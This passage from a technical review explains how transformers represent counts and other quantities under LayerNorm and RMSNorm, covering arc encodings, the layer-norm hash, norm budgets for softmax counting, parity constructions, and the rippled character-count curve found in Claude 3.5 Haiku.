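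Lin and colleagues first analyse the obvious way to embed a single number x, which is a linear layer followed by LayerNorm. The linear layer computes x**w** + k**b**, where **w** and **b** are vectors of parameters and k is a multiplier that they add for the analysis (it is normally 1). This is an arc encoding, with the bias k**b** as the reference component. If the coordinates of **w** and **b** are drawn at random with standard deviations σ_w and σ_b, the two vectors are nearly perpendicular, and the normalised output is approximately

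(x**w** + k**b**) / √(x²σ_w² + k²σ_b²)

When |x| is much larger than k, the output settles at **w**/σ_w or its negative, depending on the sign of x. When |x| is much smaller than k, it settles at **b**/σ_b. In both cases, the output stops depending on the size of x. The multiplier k therefore determines which sizes of x the output can distinguish. Ideally k would be close to x, but it cannot be set equal to x, because x**w** + x**b** is x times a fixed vector and normalisation cancels x.

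To fix this, they run nine such layers side by side, with k = 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ and so on up to 10⁴, and take a weighted average of the outputs. Each layer's weight is proportional to 1/|log(|x|/k)|, with a small constant inside the logarithm to avoid errors, so the layers whose k is closest to x count most. For x = 300, the layers with k = 100 and k = 1,000 receive about 32% and 29% of the weight.

No number between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁴ is more than a factor of about 3.2 from the nearest k. If **w** and **b** have similar norms, the layer with that k has at least 57% of the greatest possible sensitivity to a proportional change. Absolute resolution still falls as the number grows, so a difference of 1 is easy to detect at 2 but hard to detect at 5,000. Floating-point formats behave similarly because they keep a fixed number of significant digits. The encoding therefore suits summary statistics of sensor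 data, but not exact counts up to 5,000.

Lin and colleagues pretrained the whole system on about 1.9 million series and report that it outperformed the best traditional methods on two standard collections of classification tasks. Because that result also depends on the training data and the rest of the architecture, it is weak evidence of how well the embedding works by itself.

### Comparing ratios exactly

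In these embeddings, the reference component works around normalisation. Theorists have also used normalisation to cancel an unwanted factor. An attention head that attends equally to all earlier tokens computes averages, so it can output a count only as a fraction of the number of tokens. If 6 of the first 20 tokens are spaces, the head outputs 0.3. If 6 of the first 50 are, it outputs 0.12. A later step therefore can't identify two positions with the same count by comparing these outputs directly.

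Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, solve this with what they call the layer-norm hash:

φ(x, y) = LayerNorm(x, y, −x, −y)

LayerNorm here produces an output with norm 1. The negated copies of x and y make the coordinates sum to zero, so centring has no effect, and multiplying x and y by the same positive number does not change the output. An attention head can also compute 1/i at position i by averaging a value that is 1 at the first token and 0 elsewhere. The pairs (0.3, 0.05) at position 20 and (0.12, 0.02) at position 50 then both have the same hash as (6, 1). The hash stores only the ratio of its two inputs, in this case the count, and the second input serves as the reference component.

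Two unit vectors have a dot product of 1 only if they are identical. Because the angle arctan(x) is different for every x, the hashes of two numbers have a dot product of 1 exactly when the numbers are equal. Attention scores are dot products, so an attention head that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring token can look up the position with a matching count. Merrill and Sabharwal use this to simulate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. At each step, the transformer outputs a token that records what the machine wrote and how it moved. To find the symbol under the machine's tape head, the transformer uses the hashes of tape positions to look up the latest earlier step at which the tape head was in the same place.

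The comparison is exact only if the arithmetic is precise enough. The hashes of 6 and 7 have a dot product of 0.99973, which is 0.00027 below the value of 1 for a perfect match. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) state in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* that the hashes of any two different whole numbers from 0 to T have a dot product at least 1/(4(T² + 1)²) below 1. This minimum gap is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ for T = 100 and about 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ for T = 1,000.

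The gap shrinks roughly as 1/T⁴ because the angle between neighbouring numbers shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the number, and the cosine of a small angle differs from 1 by about half the square of that angle. In 32-bit arithmetic, the exact dot product for 64 and 65 already rounds to 1. The proofs avoid this by letting the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the running time. Four times the base-2 logarithm of T, plus two bits, is enough to represent the gap, or about 42 bits for T = 1,000. The proofs also assume an idealised attention that picks the best match however small the gap, whereas softmax would need enormous scores to do so.

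A network can calculate with hashed numbers without recovering them first. If s₁ and s₂ are the first two coordinates of the hash of v, then v = s₁/s₂, and Li and colleagues show that the hash of av + b is

LayerNorm(as₁ + bs₂, s₂, −(as₁ + bs₂), −s₂)

For example, to turn 6 into 2 × 6 + 1, the network starts from coordinates proportional to (6, 1) and computes coordinates proportional to (13, 1). The unknown factor cancels again. Swapping the two coordinates gives the reciprocal. Li and colleagues build on these operations to simulate a computer with random-access memory.

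These results concern what a transformer could compute with suitable weights. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their constructions do not directly imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively, and they offer no evidence that trained models contain layer-norm hashes.

### Order as a ratio

*Order by Scale* (2025) examines how a small trained transformer with attention layers but no feed-forward layers stores the order of related items in one vector. The model used a weighted sum of the item vectors and encoded the order in the relative weights. It did not use additive matrix binding, a theoretical proposal in which the model would multiply each item's vector by a matrix specific to its role, so that the same item would point in a different direction when it came first than when it came second.

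Suppose the model stores "a then b" as 0.7**a** + 0.3**b** and "b then a" as 0.3**a** + 0.7**b**, where **a** and **b** are perpendicular and have norm 1. The first vector makes an angle of 23 degrees with **a**, and the second an angle of 67 degrees. Each item serves as the reference for the other, so no constant component is necessary. Normalisation preserves the angles and therefore the order. Attention can easily produce such relative weights, because a softmax turns a difference between two scores into a ratio between two weights.

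*Order by Scale* contrasts this with onion representations in recurrent networks, which it describes as depending on absolute size. It claims the first controlled demonstration of a relative code in attention-only transformers. The layers of an onion also have fixed ratios to one another, so the two codes are more similar than the contrast suggests. They differ in whether the read-out depends on the overall scale, as it does when the GRU subtracts a layer.

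*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) studies a toy model that copies ordered pairs of tokens and represents their order by relative size. A sparse autoencoder trained on the model's activations learned one direction whose coefficient tracked how much more the model attended to the first token than to the second, with a correlation of 0.807. For 98% of the autoencoder's directions, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value. Rescaling that one coefficient made the model swap the two tokens in 49.8% of all outputs, and in 77.8% of those where the coefficient was nonzero.

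The model therefore reads order from the size of this coefficient at least much of the time. But the task only requires distinguishing two orders, which a ratio can do with a wide margin for error, so it does not test whether a transformer can read many finely spaced values from an arc. *Order by Scale* leaves the search for the mechanism in large language models to future work.

### Interference from other content

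A residual stream vector in a language model also carries information about the word, its grammar, its topic and much else. Let E be all this other content, so that the vector is A + nC + E. If E is perpendicular to both A and C, the linear read-out becomes

n/√(1 + ω²n² + r²)

where r is the norm of E divided by the norm of A. With ω = 0.01 and no other content, a quantity of 20 reads as 19.6. If E is as long as A, the same quantity reads as 14.0, and if E is twice as long, it reads as 8.9. The quantity has not changed in any of these cases.

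The errors come from variation in E between tokens, since a larger read-out weight could compensate for a constant norm. A nonlinear read-out that divides the component along C by the component along A would be unaffected by perpendicular content, but it would still make errors when content overlaps with the reference direction. If a feature of the word increases the component along A by half, a quantity of 30 reads as 20, and the error cannot be detected from these two components alone.

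The designed encodings work because they keep other content out of the vector that is normalised. At the first layer of xVal's model, the vector for a number contains only the scaled embedding and the position vector, and NuTime normalises each number's embedding before combining it with anything else. In the analysis by Shaffy and colleagues, centring removes the letters' embedding, so a text with a thousand letters has the same A as a text with none. A standard transformer normalises the whole residual stream vector, but Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs need a version that first applies a linear projection to select the few coordinates of the hash, then normalises only those.

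An ordinary pre-normalised model has no such projection. It could still protect the reading from other content by making the reference component much larger than everything that varies, and the unusually large coordinates in trained models may serve this purpose. If A is ten times as long as E, removing E changes the linear reading by only about 0.5%. But ω is inversely proportional to the norm of A, so making A ten times as long also reduces resolution by making the steps between small quantities ten times smaller.

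## Counting by attention, and the effect of where normalisation is placed

An arc encoding of a count needs a component that grows by the same amount for every item. In a transformer, attention has to collect this component, because no other sublayer moves information between tokens. But softmax attention computes an average rather than a sum, and the average of identical items does not depend on how many there are.

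### Recovering a count from an average

Suppose an attention head attends almost only to the spaces in a text. With n spaces, softmax gives each one a weight of 1/n. The head adds up n copies of the same value vector, each multiplied by 1/n, so its output is that vector regardless of n. If the head instead attends to all tokens equally, its output encodes only the proportion of spaces.

A boundary token, which occurs exactly once in every text, makes the count recoverable again. Suppose the head gives this token g times as much weight as a single space. Because the weights sum to one, the n spaces together get n/(n + g) and the boundary token gets the rest. The output therefore lies a fraction n/(n + g) of the way along the straight segment from the boundary token's value vector to the space's value vector. The last column of the table multiplies this fraction by g, as a linear read-out must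 to get small counts right.

| Weight g on the marker | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | Linear read-out for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.990 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.5 | 0.909 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.091 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 20,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.00498 | 99.5 |

With g = 1, the output moves 0.41 of the segment between n = 1 and n = 10 but only 0.08 between 10 and 100. A nonlinear read-out could undo this compression exactly, since n equals g times the fraction covered divided by the fraction left. A linear read-out falls short of the true count by n²/(n + g). For rounding to give the right count up to L, g has to be about 2L², or 20,000 for L = 100. This weight is easy to reach because softmax exponentiates the scores, so the marker's score only has to exceed a space's score by 9.9. A large g also keeps other characters from changing the count much. If letters get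 the same weight as spaces, the linear read-out for a text with 50 of each is still 49.75.

### The norm budget

Shaffy and colleagues ask how large a network's weights must be to count this way, and how this depends on normalisation. Their model has a single attention head, with no feed-forward layer, residual connection or position information. They fix the query, key and value matrices to the identity, so attention scores are dot products of embeddings. All letters share one embedding. The model therefore learns embeddings for the space, the letter and the marker, a read-out vector, and the normalisation's gain and bias if it has them.

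Suppose no learned vector may have a norm above B. The minimum norm budget is the smallest B at which some choice of vectors gives a prediction within ½ of the true count for every text of up to L characters. Shaffy and colleagues limit each vector separately because some training methods do so, and because low-precision number formats restrict the largest value a model can store. Training may fail to find suitable vectors even when they exist within the budget.

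The table shows its growth with L for a fixed number of dimensions. "Bare" means without gain or bias. In this model, pre-normalisation acts on the embeddings and post-normalisation on the head's output. Shaffy and colleagues prove that a budget of this order is necessary and sufficient.

| Attention and normalisation | Growth of the minimum norm budget |
|---|---|
| Linear attention, no normalisation | constant |
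| Softmax, post-normalisation with learned gain | L^(3/4) |
| Softmax, no normalisation | L |
| Softmax, pre-normalisation with learned gain | L |
| Softmax, bare post-normalisation | L^(3/2) |
| Softmax, bare pre-normalisation | no budget suffices beyond a finite length |

Linear attention uses the scores directly as weights, without softmax. Each space then adds the same vector to the output, so one fixed read-out gives the exact count at all lengths.

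With 16 dimensions and every norm limited to 100, the explicit softmax constructions count up to 928 with post-normalisation and a learned gain, 169 without normalisation, and 54 with post-normalisation but no learned gain.

### Why an arc needs less magnification than a segment

Normalising the output can make counting easier, even though it discards the vector's norm, because it cancels softmax's division by the total attention weight. This leaves the marker's contribution plus n equal steps, which normalisation projects onto an arc. Post-normalisation thus replaces the compression caused by softmax with a weaker one.

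For L = 100 spaces, normalisation distorts the count less than softmax does. Let r be the size of the contribution from all 100 spaces relative to the marker's. Softmax divides by 1 + r, whereas normalisation divides by √(1 + r²) if the two contributions are perpendicular. At r = 0.1, a linear read-out gives 100/1.1 = 90.9 on the segment produced by softmax and 100/1.005 = 99.5, which just rounds to 100, on the arc produced by normalisation. Softmax needs r = 0.005 to be equally accurate. The contribution of one space is then 1/20,000 of the marker's on the segment and 1/1,000 on the arc, so the read-out has to magnify it by 20,000 and 1,000 respectively. In general, the magnification grows as L² on the segment and as L^(3/2) on the arc.

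The norms needed to produce these factors depend on how many learned vectors can contribute. Without normalisation, a longer space embedding makes the segment longer, so the embedding and the read-out can supply the 20,000 together, with norms of about 141 each in the simplest construction. With bare post-normalisation, the output always has norm √d, so longer embeddings do not lengthen the segment. The read-out has to supply all of the factor except this √d, which takes a norm of 250 in 16 dimensions. A learned gain multiplies each coordinate before the read-out does, so both can contribute to the magnification, and norms of about 19 are enough.

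The gain helps partly because of how weights count towards the budget. The gain and the read-out vector affect the prediction only through their product, so a longer read-out vector could have the same effect without the gain. Shaffy and colleagues acknowledge that the budget depends on how a model splits its weights into vectors. The lower magnification on the arc doesn't depend on this split.

### Normalising before attention

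Bare pre-normalisation gives every embedding norm √d when it enters the head, so the attention scores lie between −√d and √d, and g can be at most e^(2√d). Counting to L requires g to grow as L², so the longest countable text has length of order e^√d. In 16 dimensions g cannot exceed about 2,981, and the bounds in the proof put the maximum length between 27 and 110. A larger read-out vector widens the gaps between counts but can't make the gaps equal.

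This limit disappears if the model has learned query and key matrices, or a learned gain that lengthens the normalised embeddings. Ordinary transformers have these matrices, so the result doesn't mean that pre-normalised language models can't count past some fixed length. In those models, the next sublayer receives the count through a normalised stream, so the count also lies on something like an arc, mixed with the other content.

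### Choosing a count instead of calculating it

All these budgets assume a regression read-out, in which the model outputs one number that is then rounded. A classification read-out has a vector for every possible count and picks the count with the highest score. On the arc, the vector for count c can point at the angle that encodes c. Its score is then proportional to the cosine of the difference between that angle and the actual angle, so the correct count scores highest. Every class vector can have norm 1, however large L is.

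Classification avoids the growing norms because it only has to tell neighbouring counts apart, whereas regression has to space them equally. It also removes the limit on bare pre-normalisation. However, it needs L + 1 output vectors instead of one, and the differences between scores shrink as the count grows. With 16 dimensions and each space's contribution a hundredth the size of the marker's, the scores for 99 and 100 differ by about 0.00005 when the true count is 100. For 999 and 1,000, the difference is about 0.00000002.

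A language model's output layer is also a classifier, with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. If a number is a single token, the layer doesn't have to straighten an arc or a segment, but the differences in score are so small that noise could easily exceed them.

### What training found

Shaffy and colleagues trained both read-outs on the bare post-normalised model with 16 dimensions and 64-bit arithmetic. For texts of up to 1,000 characters, the regression model got every input right with all 1,001 counts on an arc of less than 0.0002 radians. The arc in their construction is about 0.03 radians long, but training kept shrinking the arc because the squared error falls as it gets shorter and straighter. Neighbouring counts ended up about 2 × 10⁻⁷ radians apart. Noise of 0.001 radians, the level assumed in the previous section's example, would make neighbouring counts impossible to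 tell apart reliably on either arc.

The classifier spread the counts over 1.7 radians and kept its class vectors below norm 7. At L = 1,000, one of three training runs got every input right, and the other two reached 99.99% and 99.8%. Training worked only when the model also learned a multiplier for all the scores, and this multiplier averaged about 350,000 at this length. Bounded class vectors were enough to rank the right answer first, but the model needed the multiplier to separate the right answer's probability from those of its neighbours.

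An experiment tested these growth rates by limiting the norms to B and measuring the longest range that training could reach. Without normalisation, the range grew as B^1.00, against a predicted B. With bare post-normalisation, it grew as B^0.68, close to the predicted B^(2/3). Adding a learned gain extended the range at least tenfold at every limit from 100 upward, but the range grew as B^1.00 rather than the predicted B^(4/3). At a limit of 3,000, training reached 10,000 while the construction guarantees 86,535, so the optimiser was limiting the range. The experiment therefore did not confirm the B^(4/3) rate, which is proven and is the most surprising of the predictions.

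Even the unnormalised softmax model was hard to train with ordinary gradient descent. After 20 million updates on texts of up to 250 characters, the models were right on about 99% of held-out inputs, but only one of six runs was right on all inputs. The norms grew large enough early in training, but the marker's weight g lagged far behind.

### Counting colours in larger grids

Earlier experiments had suggested that both softmax and normalisation are harmful. In *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers*, Ouellette, Pfister and Jud (2023) trained one-layer transformers on grids of coloured cells. For each cell, the model had to output the number of cells in the grid with the same colour, or zero if the cell was background. Training grids had up to 6 × 6 cells, and test grids were larger. The table gives the percentage of grids with every cell correct.

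| Model | 6 × 6 | 10 × 10 | 12 × 12 | 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: softmax and LayerNorm | 32.5 | 25.4 | 27.4 | 31.1 |
| Neither | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No softmax, LayerNorm after attention | 99.97 | 80.9 | 46.0 | 30.2 |
| No softmax, LayerNorm after the feed-forward layer | 97.5 | 40.5 | 28.0 | 28.3 |

The model with neither operation kept its perfect score even on 100 × 100 grids. It had learned to give each cell of the same colour a weight of about 0.23, add up the weights and divide the sum by 0.23. This is linear attention without normalisation, for which the theory gives a constant budget.

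The standard model failed even on grids of the size it was trained on. Ouellette and colleagues attribute the failure to softmax. A head that attends only to cells of one colour always outputs 1, however many there are, as with the spaces above. Their grids had no boundary token to provide a fixed amount for comparison, so the failure does not show that softmax attention cannot count when such a token is present.

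With LayerNorm, in contrast, the models learned the task but could not extend it to larger counts. Ouellette and colleagues found that predictions tended to be right when the vector entering LayerNorm had a standard deviation of about 0.001 or less, and wrong when it was higher. They conclude that the network learned to keep the standard deviation at a value that the gain could compensate for, but only for the counts it had seen in training. LayerNorm's constant ε, if it had its default value, may instead have let vectors this short largely keep their norms. The models would then have failed on larger counts because those counts made the vectors too long for ε to have this effect.

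The norm budgets suggest a third possible reason why larger transformers fail on long inputs, though Shaffy and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis. A 12 × 12 grid has four times as many cells as a 6 × 6 grid, so in their model the minimum budget with a learned gain is about 2.8 times as large. Weights just large enough for the smaller grid are therefore too small for the larger one, whatever algorithm they implement.

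### Keeping a parity decision confident

LayerNorm can also help with a task related to counting. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a transformer that decides whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The task is hard because a single bit has little influence on an average over a long string, even though flipping it reverses the correct answer.

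In their construction, one head averages over the whole string to get k/n, where k is the number of 1s, and uses a marker at the start to get 1/n. A feed-forward layer then computes, at each position i,

(1/n) · [max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)]

which is 1/n at position k and 0 everywhere else. For k = 3, the bracket equals 1 − 4 + 3 = 0 at position 1, 0 − 2 + 2 = 0 at position 2 and 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 at position 3. Two more heads compare odd positions with even ones to see which kind contains this spike. Their combined output s is positive if k is odd and negative if it is even.

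The construction gave the correct answer on every test string of up to 1,000 bits, but s shrinks roughly as 1/n². At n = 100 with a typical setting, s has a magnitude of about 0.00015, so the correct answer gets a probability of 0.50004. Chiang and Cholak fix this by putting s and −s into a vector whose other entries are zero and applying LayerNorm. The first coordinate becomes √(d/2) or −√(d/2) however small s is, so the probability no longer depends on the length of the string.

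This works exactly only if ε is zero. With ε = 10⁻⁵, LayerNorm can enlarge a vector at most 316-fold, so the output still weakens for long enough strings. Their tests show this weakening, although it is slower than without LayerNorm. They also could not get a transformer to learn the task, despite trying many settings. Even a small change to the weight that computes k/n makes it hard for gradient descent to find the solution again.

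*A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) uses a similar device for strings without any 1s. It computes 1/(2n) − k/n, which is positive for k = 0 and negative for any other count. In both constructions, the output depends only on the sign of a value. Normalisation helps here because it preserves the sign and can enlarge a small value. The grid task instead required the size of the number, which normalisation removes unless the vector also contains a reference component. The positive and negative findings about LayerNorm are therefore compatible.

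### Many kinds of item

The counting model of Shaffy and colleagues has to distinguish only spaces, letters and the marker, whereas a language model has tens of thousands of tokens. If the embedding of every kind of token were perpendicular to all the others, an average over the text would keep their counts separate. When there are more kinds of token than dimensions, some embeddings must overlap. If two embeddings of norm 1 have an overlap of 0.1, 50 occurrences of one token add 5 to the count of the other.

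Shaffy and colleagues summarise two studies of this problem. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai et al., 2024) describes a transformer that avoids the problem by having enough dimensions to represent the vocabulary. In another construction from that paper, attention selects the token to count, but the feed-forward network must become more sensitive to small input changes as the counting range grows. In *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2025), the model outputs how often each token occurs in the sequence. With a boundary token, the model can compare tokens in pairs and needs only one hidden neuron, whereas the softmax constructions without that token need a hidden neuron for every symbol.

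### Item counting in language models

Trained language models may count differently from all these constructions. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that small counts appear in lower layers and larger ones in progressively higher layers. This suggests a running counter that passes from item to item. Within one layer, a token can't read a total that the previous token is still computing, so each such step takes another layer, and the number of layers limits how high the counter can go.

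*Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy* (Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models on lists such as "apple, apple, apple". The table shows how often models were exactly right when they had to answer immediately.

| Model | Layers | 11–20 items | 21–30 | 31–40 | 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 38% | 13% | 6% | 0% |
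| Llama3-8B | 32 | 80% | 49% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 62 | 100% | 70% | 40% | 0% |

The order fits a limit set by depth, but these models also differ in size and training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised for mathematics, was right on 95% of lists with 11 to 20 items, compared with 38% for the general model of the same size. Training therefore matters a lot at these lengths, but the specialised model was right on only 4% of lists with more than 30 items.

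Qwen2.5-7B counted more accurately when the list was split into groups of six to nine items and the model wrote down each group's count before adding them. Its accuracy rose to 95% for lists of 11 to 20 items and to 24% for lists of 41 to 50. To see how this works, Hasani and colleagues copied the activation of a single token into an empty counting prompt and recorded the number the model gave. When the token was the last comma of a group, the model reliably gave that group's count, and the count restarted after each separator. Zeroing the activations of a group's last item and comma sharply reduced the probability of the correct count for that group.

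They also swapped activations between two prompts. In their example, one response lists group counts of 7, 4 and 8, which total 19, and the other lists 5, 6 and 3, which total 14. Swapping the activations for the second group in layers 18 to 24 changes the totals to 21 and 12, as it should if those activations carry the 4 and the 6. Averaged over many such pairs, the model's answers followed the swapped counts. This is causal evidence about where the counts are, but because the swap moves complete activation vectors, it cannot show whether a count is encoded as an angle, a coefficient or a norm.

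Shaffy and colleagues studied the geometry of counts in Qwen3-4B, using prompts with 256 items, of which 1 to 100 were of the kind to be counted. At the end of the network, the average activations for neighbouring counts between 91 and 100 were 0.45 times as far apart as those between 1 and 10. This resembles the crowding on a segment or an arc, but the higher counts varied along about seven dimensions, too many for a single arc. The distances were also measured in the residual stream before its final normalisation, so they include differences in norm. The list length was fixed, and in that case their softmax model predicts even spacing if all items get equal attention.

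A linear probe on the same model worked best after the first of its 36 blocks, where it identified the exact count in about two thirds of held-out prompts with 0 to 256 matching items. This is hard to explain with a counter that needs a new layer for every step, but a plain average is enough when the list length is fixed, because the proportion of matching items then determines their number.

A model may not use the copy of a count that a probe finds. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Linear probes could recover the count at every depth tested, most precisely in the early layers. But interventions showed that the models did not use this linear coordinate at the point where they produce the answer. According to the paper, the output depends on the directions belonging to the answer tokens, which are not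 specific to counting. This read-out is closer to classification than to regression.

Several other studies trace errors to the steps between the internal count and the answer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) attributes failures on repeated tokens to how information is routed. In *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues attribute errors to a geometric bottleneck in the read-out, even for single-digit counts. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) found that models often compute the right number of letters in a word and then fail to output it. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the encoding lacks resolution.

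## Character counts on a curved line in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Experiments on item counting have mostly shown where a language model holds a count, and much less about the count's geometry. Researchers know more about the geometry of another quantity, the number of characters since the last line break. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced this count through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the activation vector moves along a curve that winds through several dimensions as the count grows. This curve is a feature manifold, meaning a curve or surface in activation space along which a quantity varies continuously.

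### The line-breaking task

Source code, emails and court rulings often have a maximum line width. A model continuing such a text has to decide whether each new word fits on the current line. The input doesn't give the line width or the number of characters in each token, so the model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, subtract that count from the width, and compare the remainder with the length of the next word.

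One test prompt has lines of up to 50 characters and ends with "element with atomic number 13, also called". That last line is 42 characters long, so 8 characters are left. The next word is "aluminum", which needs 10 characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths of 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 150 characters, breaking only between words. Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line it predicted the newline token in the right places with high probability.

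### A curve and ten features

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream in an early layer over all tokens with the same character count, which gave one mean vector for each count from 1 to 150. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance. The means trace something like a helix in the first three directions and a more complicated twist in the other three.

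Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the count in a different form, using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten of its features were each active over a particular range of distances from the start of the line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from about 45 to 65. Features for larger counts covered wider ranges. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons in animal brains that fire when the animal is at a particular location.

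The features and the curve are two descriptions of the same object. At a count of 50, both features above are partly active, and the mean vector lies on the curve between their two directions. Gurnee and colleagues reconstructed the 150 means closely from the ten features alone, with slight kinks where the curve passes a feature's direction. Crosscoders of different sizes divided the curve into similar ranges, so the division is not arbitrary, although some features also depended on the width of the line.

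A crosscoder can find features without researchers specifying a quantity in advance. Gurnee and colleagues first used only probes and made little progress, because they were probing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. But features break the computation into many small interactions, and a single rotation of the curve can summarise a whole family of these interactions.

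### Why a linear probe works on a curve

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, meaning it accounts for 98.5% of the variance in the count. A linear probe only tests whether the count rises steadily along some direction, not how the vector varies in other directions, so this result does not establish that the count is simply a coefficient along one direction.

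Suppose a model represents the count n as a point on a helix:

(cos(2πn/75), sin(2πn/75), n/100)

A linear probe on the third coordinate recovers n exactly. But each step from one count to the next covers 0.084 around the circle and only 0.01 along the axis, so most of the distance between neighbouring counts is in the two coordinates that the probe does not use.

A linear probe can read the count from a curve even if no component of the curve is linear in the count. If the counts are evenly spaced along half a circle, from −90 to 90 degrees, the sine of the angle alone predicts the count with an R² of 96/π⁴, or about 0.986. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues found a real example in embeddings of words for historical years (*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, 2026). All the components of these embeddings vary like sine waves, but a linear probe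 can combine them to decode the year, and each additional higher-frequency wave improves its resolution.

An R² of 0.985 is therefore compatible with a line, a helix or half a circle. Gurnee and colleagues also trained classification probes, with one vector for each of the 150 counts. The probes had a root mean squared error of 5 characters, so the count in these early layers is approximate. Six directions accounted for 82% of the variance among the 150 probe vectors, which again is more than a line would need.

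### Why the curve ripples

Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between the number of dimensions and the need to distinguish the counts. A model could distinguish them by giving each its own perpendicular direction, but this would take 150 dimensions. Their simplest example starts with 150 vectors of norm 1, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. They treat the counts as a closed loop, with 150 next to 1, to avoid special cases at the ends. They then look for the best approximation to these similarities in five dimensions.

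In the ideal arrangement, the similarity of two vectors depends only on how far apart their counts are. The best approximation then consists of sine and cosine waves around the loop. If φ is a count's angle on the loop and only very close neighbours should be similar, the five coordinates are approximately

(1, √2 cos φ, √2 sin φ, √2 cos 2φ, √2 sin 2φ)/√5

The slower wave completes one cycle and the faster one two, which produces ripples when the curve is drawn in three dimensions. If the angles of two such vectors differ by Δ, their dot product is (1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ)/5.

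| Distance between two counts | 0 | 15 | 30 | 44 | 60 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in five dimensions | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

The similarity falls below zero and then becomes positive again, rather than levelling off at zero. The same effect, called ringing, occurs in signal processing when a filter removes the high frequencies from a sharp peak. In Haiku, the mean vectors, the probe vectors and the directions of the ten features all show it.

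Every vector in this example has norm 1, so RMSNorm would preserve all the differences between them. Gurnee and colleagues imposed the same condition in a simulation by confining 100 points to a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with similar ringing.

The waves fit Haiku's curve well, explaining at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, which by definition explain as much variance as possible. They fall short because Haiku's resolution becomes coarser as the count grows, while pure waves have the same resolution at every count.

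Karkada and colleagues offer another explanation of ripples, based on how often pairs of words occur near each other in text. For words such as months or years, this rate depends mainly on how far apart in time the two are. Simple word-embedding models learn the main patterns in these rates. Karkada and colleagues prove that the patterns are again sine and cosine waves, and that the higher-frequency waves are the ripples. They found the same shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models.

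The two explanations share much of their mathematics, since similarity depends only on distance in both, but they differ in where the similarity comes from. Word statistics explain character counts less directly, because Haiku has to compute those counts from the lengths of tokens. But the word-embedding models in this theory have no normalisation layer, so ripples alone are not evidence that a network has adapted to normalisation.

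### The argument from normalisation

Gurnee and colleagues connect the curve to normalisation in a brief argument about resolution. If counts lay at equal distances along a ray, the model would need either very long vectors for large counts or very small gaps between neighbouring counts. Normalisation makes this worse because the ray's projection onto a sphere spans at most 180 degrees, however long the ray is. The arc encoding covers 90 degrees for quantities from zero upwards, and 180 if they can also be negative.

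With 150 counts on a straight line, the best arrangement puts the middle count at the reference direction and the first and last at about 45 degrees on either side. The closest neighbours are then about 0.38 degrees apart. In the five-dimensional example, neighbours are about 3.4 degrees apart, nearly nine times as far. The whole loop is about 510 degrees long, which is possible because a curve on a sphere in several dimensions can keep turning without crossing itself. A real character count would lose some of this advantage, because the loop makes 1 and 150 neighbours and a character count must keep them apart.

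Gurnee and colleagues support this reasoning with geometry. They did not test whether the curve became straighter in a model trained without normalisation layers, or when those layers were changed in Haiku. The limit of 180 degrees does not by itself rule out an arc for 150 counts. Whether a gap of 0.38 degrees is too small depends on the amount of noise and interference, which they do not specify. A need to compare two counts could also favour a curve, even in a network that preserved norm.

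### Building the count from token lengths

Attention heads in the first two layers construct the curve from token embeddings that already encode the length of each token. The average embeddings for lengths of 1 to 14 characters lie roughly on a circle, with a third component that oscillates.

Each counting head in the first layer uses the previous newline as a reference point. The head attends to the newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. One head switches after about four tokens and then attends to roughly the previous four to eight. A token has about four characters on average, so full attention to the newline corresponds to an estimate of about 16 characters for this head. Attention to the other tokens raises the estimate, with a correction if they are longer or shorter than average.

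The newline resembles the boundary token in the theoretical constructions for counting with softmax, because it competes for attention with the tokens the head counts. A single head covers only a limited range, and its output in the first layer lies almost on a straight ray. But the heads switch away from the newline at different distances, and their rays point in different directions, so their outputs sum to a curve.

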